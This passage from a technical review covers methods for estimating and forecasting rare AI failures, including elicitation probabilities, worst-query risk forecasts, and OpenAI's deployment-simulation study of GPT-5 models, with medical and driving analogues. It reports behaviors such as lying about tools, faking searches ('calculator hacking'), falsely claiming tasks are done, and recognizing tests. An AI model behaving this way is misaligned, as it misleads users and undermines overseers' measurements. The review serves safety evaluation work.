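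They also propose a new form of splitting. Small random steps are hard to define for text, so their method changes activations instead of words. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 activations from just before the last layer, then runs splitting on a population of 2,000. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The steps are guided by gradients of the fitted distribution, which pull the activations toward typical values, while the rising levels push them toward values that produce the target token. Importance sampling instead uses gradients of the target token's logit.

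The table compares this method with QLD under two versions of the loss. The first penalizes an estimate ten times too low the same as one ten times too high. The second is close to Wu and Hilton's loss, where the low estimate is penalized almost five times as much as the high one. Losses are comparable only within the same version.

| Model | QLD, equal costs | Splitting, equal costs | QLD, underestimates cost more | Splitting, underestimates cost more |
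|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting does better than QLD when the loss weights overestimates and underestimates equally, although they are nearly tied on the two-layer model. QLD does better on all three models when underestimates count more, because it tends to overestimate. The importance samplers do far worse under both weightings, with average losses of 225 to 707 under equal weighting. Their losses depend heavily on a constant that sets the penalty for an estimate of zero.

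The choice of loss can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method H's estimates are always ten times too high, while method L's are exactly right for nine events out of ten and 100 times too low for the tenth. When costs are equal, an error by a factor of *m* in either direction gives a loss of about 2√m + 2/√m − 4, so H has an average loss of 3.0 and L has 1.6. Under Wu and Hilton's loss, H has 1.4 and L has 9.4.

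But H's advantage doesn't mean that its estimates contain more information. Multiplying all of L's estimates by ten would reduce its loss from 9.4 to 1.9. An evaluator who worries about underestimates can add such a safety margin to any method, although multiplying leaves an estimate of zero unchanged.

Parulekar and Liu's reference probabilities are uncertain, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. When they left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model under equal costs. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD. Its errors varied widely between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude depending on the model and text source, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD.

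The estimates also depend heavily on which distribution is fitted. In a check with 12 tokens and hexadecimal text, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one token with the default heavy-tailed distribution, and for 11 with a normal distribution. The method may also count activations that no text can produce.

### Rare responses to a fixed query

In Wu and Hilton's task, a random input determines a single output token, whereas a chatbot's response is usually a long text that varies even when the query stays the same. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behavior.

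To estimate the probability of rare harmful responses, some researchers create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They sample responses from this version, judge whether each is harmful, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method requires access to the model's weights, and it works well only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful response as the original.

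Angell and colleagues checked the method on five models with 313 harmful requests, using 10,000 plain samples per request as the reference. Their estimates generally matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. As in the tests of Llama 2, repeated sampling revealed many more failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times.

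Rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by orders of magnitude. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability for one model rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 after a harmless-looking rewording. The first figure is too small to check with 10,000 plain samples, and the comparison with the reference excluded every request for which those samples contained no harmful response. The method's accuracy for the smallest probabilities is therefore unknown.

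Splitting can also work on text while the model is writing it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a batch of unfinished responses at intervals and group them by signals from inside the model. They copy responses in groups that have few, drop some from crowded groups, and adjust the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups, but poor groups make it less precise. The method doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

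### Forecasting the worst query among many

An elicitation probability describes one query, while a deployed model may receive billions. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred queries to forecast what will happen with many more. They forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold.
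- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one unwanted response when the model answers each of the *n* queries once.

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

Like the CLEVER score, the forecasts rely on extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest values behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

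ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the top score among *n* queries, they look for the score Q that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting S(Q) to 1/n gives

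−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b, which appears to be a sign slip because it does not follow from the line before. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the top query has an elicitation probability of 0.001 among 100 queries and 0.01 among 1,000. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten. Between them, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and the forecast is that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

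| Number of queries | −log p for the top query | Elicitation probability of the top query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

Here *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −15.58. With the sign as printed, these values would give 0.99 for 100,000 queries instead of 0.13.

To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate *n* queries. They take most of the elicitation probabilities from the evaluation set and the few in the extreme tail from the fitted line.

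### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the tests concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from small random subsets and compared these forecasts with the results for larger held-out subsets.

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it depends mainly on ordinary queries rather than the most dangerous ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

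| Forecast | Queries used for the forecast | Held-out queries | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 100 to 1,000 | Not fixed | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Across the settings for worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts are usually informative, but an evaluator can't tell in advance which ones will miss badly.

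The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would output one specific sentence containing the dangerous information. Computing this takes only one run of the model, but it ignores every other way of giving the same answer. Angell and colleagues propose their importance sampling method as a replacement.

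Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting those that contained a key term. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the highest probability in the evaluation set would not change. This is encouraging, but the test was easier. With 100 to 500 responses per query, the smallest nonzero probability they could measure was 0.002, which left little room for errors of many orders of magnitude.

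The forecasts were less useful for making decisions. In one experiment, an evaluator with a fixed budget had to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one to write attack queries. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

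### Why held-out queries are a weaker test than deployment

In the misuse tests, the queries used to make a forecast and the held-out queries came from the same collection. The comparison therefore tests whether the fitted line still holds as the number of queries grows, but not the method's assumption that real users send similar queries.

Suppose the forecast of 0.13 for 100,000 queries is correct for the kind of query in the evaluation set. Suppose also that, after release, one query in 10,000 comes from people who have found a better attack, and that each of these queries has an elicitation probability of 0.5. About ten of the 100,000 queries will then use the new attack, and the worst-query risk will be at least 0.5. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries from the old source contains none of these attacks, and neither does a held-out set of any size from that source.

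Angell and colleagues' test of a similar forecast has the further weakness that its simulated deployment included few new topics. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and randomly assigned 30% of the resulting prompts to evaluation and 70% to the simulated deployment, so almost every request appeared in both groups.

The tests also cover a much smaller increase in scale than a real release. Jones and colleagues forecast at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an increase of six. They suggest drawing evaluation queries from past use or a small beta test, which would make them more like the queries the model receives after release. Attackers could still change their queries once they see how the new model responds.

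## Comparing predicted with observed failures after release

Unlike Jones and colleagues, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared their forecasts with models' replies to real users after release. Their study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series, which people used in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026.

### How deployment simulation works

The method, called deployment simulation, reuses conversations with the current model to test its successor:

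1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each one with everything that came before it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any to the list of behaviors to track.
4. Have a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, check every reply for each behavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
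5. Freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
6. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies and 30 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and made one forecast per behavior for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 60 in total.

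The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before any of its members had looked at the outcomes.

### What the forecasts got right

The 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

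The simulation also predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common. The comparison method used difficult prompts from past conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Those prompts covered only nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the actual rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

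Part of this gap comes from one behavior, extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts about it, so the prediction from those prompts was no change for all three releases, which counts as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation's predictions were right in 9 of 10 cases and those from the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but the comparison rests on very few cases.

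### The comparison with assuming no change

A developer could also forecast that each behavior will be as common as it was in the last release. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
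|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have underestimated it by a factor of about three.

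To compare the two methods over all 20 behaviors, Williams and colleagues used a loss that is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true rate. If the forecast is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies,

loss = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) ÷ N

The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average loss was slightly higher. A significance test did not support the researchers' prediction that it would be lower (p = 0.66). The April forecasts had looked better at first (p = 0.20), but only because a transcription error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

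The simulation had lower loss than the difficult prompts for six of nine behaviors (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison method after seeing the outcomes.

They point out that the simulation did better on the behaviors that mattered most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It missed by a smaller factor than the no-change forecast on 8 of these 11 behaviors, and on 3 of the other 9. This is weaker support than it seems, because nobody knows before the release which behaviors will change. The no-change forecast is also certain to miss by a factor of at least 1.5 on the first group and by less than that on the second, so even a mediocre method could look good on the first group and bad on the second.

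Forecasts with a correlation of 0.91 can still fail to beat an assumption of no change, because the behaviors differ enormously in how common they are. The grader flagged fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but remarks about being in a test in only about 2. Any forecast that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviors, the correlation with observed rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The correlation between the predicted and actual change since GPT-5.2 is only 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking.

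### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation with openings from real GPT-5.4 conversations. The total error is then a product:

actual ÷ forecast = (new simulation ÷ forecast) × (actual ÷ new simulation)

The first factor is the effect of the changed openings, and the second is the effect of the simulated environment. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the simulation with new openings gives 30, and the actual rate is 60. The openings then account for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2, so the actual rate is three times the forecast. If the actual rate had been 15, the two errors would have partly canceled, and the forecast would have been only a third too high.

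For GPT-5.4, the changed openings alone would have put predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed the problem.

Tool use is harder to simulate because the result of a web search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. They showed a third model pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked which was real. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and similar material. With that access, the transcripts were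 hard for a model to tell apart, but the comparison didn't test a forecast of failures after release.

A developer can measure the environment error before a release by simulating conversations with the current model and comparing them with its real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 from such a check on GPT-5.5. It also forecasts the change between models by comparing a simulation of each, to cancel out biases that persist from one model to the next.

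Such a correction would have improved some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts but made at least one worse. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives 54, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast. For help with non-violent crime, the same correction would have changed the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the actual rate was 11.4.

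OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it reports in the GPT-5.6 document that it could not validate them fairly because the simulation had since changed too much. Fixing a forecast in advance is of little use if the method of measuring the outcome later changes.

### One grader for both measurements

Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it hides any mistake the grader makes both times. Suppose a model deceives users in 40 of 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of these cases. The forecast and the measured rate will both be about 20 per 100,000, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high.

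False alarms matter too, because the behaviors are so rare. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless replies would add 30 cases per 100,000, which is almost the measured rate of calculator hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the software that removes personal details from conversations may have caused some replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, and that it may have affected GPT-5.5 and its predecessor differently.

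As with attack success rates, the remedy is to have people label a random sample of replies, including some the grader didn't flag. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier releases. But the graders for dishonest behavior also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they will miss deception if that reasoning no longer reveals it in future models.

### Models that recognize a test

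A forecast, like an attack success rate, could be too low because the model recognizes the test. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation. Exam-style questions and other obvious features of the format seem to have made the traditional evaluations easy to identify.

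Statements that someone was testing its alignment appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from traditional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation avoids most of the usual clues that reveal a test, although a model could recognize one without writing that down.

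### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which one would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

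Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The correlation between WildChat forecasts and actual rates was 0.65. They also ranked the models separately for each behavior, to remove the effect of some behaviors being more common than others. The predicted and actual rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57, so public data can help compare models as well as behaviors.

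The forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used in the forecasts contained at most two user messages, so they resemble a modern agent's work very little.

### Why ordinary traffic says little about attackers

The conversations in these studies come mostly from people who were not trying to break the model. The ChatGPT sample also left out temporary chats, chats with attached files, business accounts, and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. A careful attacker's conversations could easily fall into one of these excluded categories.

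Sample size also limits the method. OpenAI states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Extreme-value forecasting is meant to estimate the rates of rarer failures, but it also depends on the sample containing the right kind of query.

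Attack tests, by contrast, do not measure how often a model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and cautions that the earlier models' results on these prompts do not represent real traffic. In another of its tests, attackers can adapt over several messages, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. A developer needs such tests to learn what a determined attacker can do, and a simulation to learn what ordinary users will encounter.

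### Field tests in medicine and driving

Outside language models, no published study appears to compare gradient-based anomaly scores or minimal adversarial distances with failures recorded in routine use. The closest studies test other scores or use other outcomes.

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing predicted with observed failures after release, in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*. They studied a network that outlines the liver in CT scans and was already in use at a cancer center. Three readers rated its outlines on scans from routine care, and an outline counted as a failure if most readers thought it needed major editing. The researchers tested six scores for detecting these failures, with thresholds chosen on 400 other patients. The table gives the AUROC for four of the scores.

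| Score | 400 internal scans, 13 failures | 100 external scans, 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Energy score | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Variation among five networks' predictions | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Agreement among five networks' outlines | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The best score measures how closely the outlines from five versions of the network match at the liver's surface. It flagged every failure, but also 12% of the acceptable internal outlines, or about 46 false alarms for 13 failures. The energy score was nearly useless. The best score's result is promising and comes from realistic data, but it rests on 18 failures, and Bennett and colleagues introduced the score themselves.

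Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) included a gradient-based score in a larger study of chest X-rays, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the parts of an image that raise a class's score, and measured the concentration of these marks on the chest. They trained two networks on images from one US hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. The images came from labeled test sets, not records of errors in use.

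The Grad-CAM score separated one network's correct positive findings from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. A simple measure of confidence, the distance between the logit and the decision threshold, reached 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Chapagai and colleagues also fitted an error detector at the original hospital, with and without the Grad-CAM score. Adding the score lowered the detector's AUROC in Hanoi by 0.023, because concentrated marks were slightly more common with errors at the original hospital but more common with correct answers in Hanoi. Their confidence intervals rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011 from adding the score for either network at any site.

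Some studies report a failure after release but no earlier vulnerability estimate to compare it with. For example, *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a system's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a hospital.

In driving, the best field records are disengagements, in which a self-driving system gives up control or a person takes over. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) trained a predictor on recordings from BMW test drives. On a dataset with 14 hours of autonomous driving, the predictor identified failures seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 20%. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used more than 2,600 disengagements from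 over six months of test drives. Both predictors learned from past disengagements, so their results show that such failures are predictable but do not show that a robustness or OOD score predicts them.

Other driving studies replace field failures with something easier to observe. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) counted disagreements with a human driver's recorded maneuvers. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) correlated a model's uncertainty with driving errors in a simulator.

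*Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) tested an out-of-distribution score on a small robot that had to stop for an obstacle. The robot hit the obstacle in 5 of 40 runs. In every run, including those five, at least one image scored above the threshold. A score can therefore detect the problem without preventing the accident, because the robot needs time to compute the score and stop.

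### A validation design for a gradient-based score

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a gradient-based score can warn of a classifier's errors on images from a new scanner. These studies suggest the following test:

1. Define the outcome. An error is a disagreement between the classifier and the majority of three radiologists, who see neither its answer nor the score.
2. Choose the baselines. These should include the largest softmax probability, the logit margin, and a score that combines feature size with the output probabilities. The test is worthwhile mainly for gradients from earlier layers, since last-layer gradients add no information.
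3. Fit two predictors of error on labeled images from the old scanners. One uses only the baselines, and the other adds the gradient score. Each gives a probability of error for every image.
4. Freeze both predictors, the classifier, the software, the sample size and the statistical test, and register them publicly. If the software has to change later, keep the old version running alongside the new one.
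5. Compute both predictions for each new image as it arrives, before anyone labels it.
6. Have the radiologists label a random sample of the new images, including those that both predictors consider safe. With an error rate of 5%, about 2,000 images would give 100 errors, compared with the 18 failures in the liver study.
7. Compare the predictors by their average loss.

The loss for one image is −log(predicted probability of error) if the classifier was wrong, and −log(1 − predicted probability of error) if it was right. For example, the baseline predictor might give an image a 10% chance of error, while the predictor that also uses the gradient score gives it 30%. If the classifier was wrong, the losses are 2.30 and 1.20, so the gradient score improved the prediction. If it was right, they are 0.11 and 0.36, so the gradient score made the prediction worse.

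The main statistic is the average difference between the two losses. The evaluator estimates its 95% interval by repeatedly resampling patients rather than images, because errors on the same patient's images tend to occur together. The gradient score passes if the whole interval shows an improvement larger than a minimum fixed in advance. The evaluator should also report the change in AUROC and in AUGRC, the average rate of undetected errors, because better-calibrated probabilities can improve the loss without improving the ranking of errors.

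Passing the test at one hospital would not show that the score works elsewhere, because the relation between score and error can reverse at another hospital. Evaluators should therefore test the same frozen predictors at several hospitals and count each hospital as one result. If a useless score were equally likely to help or hurt at each of five hospitals, independently, it would help at all five only one time in 32.
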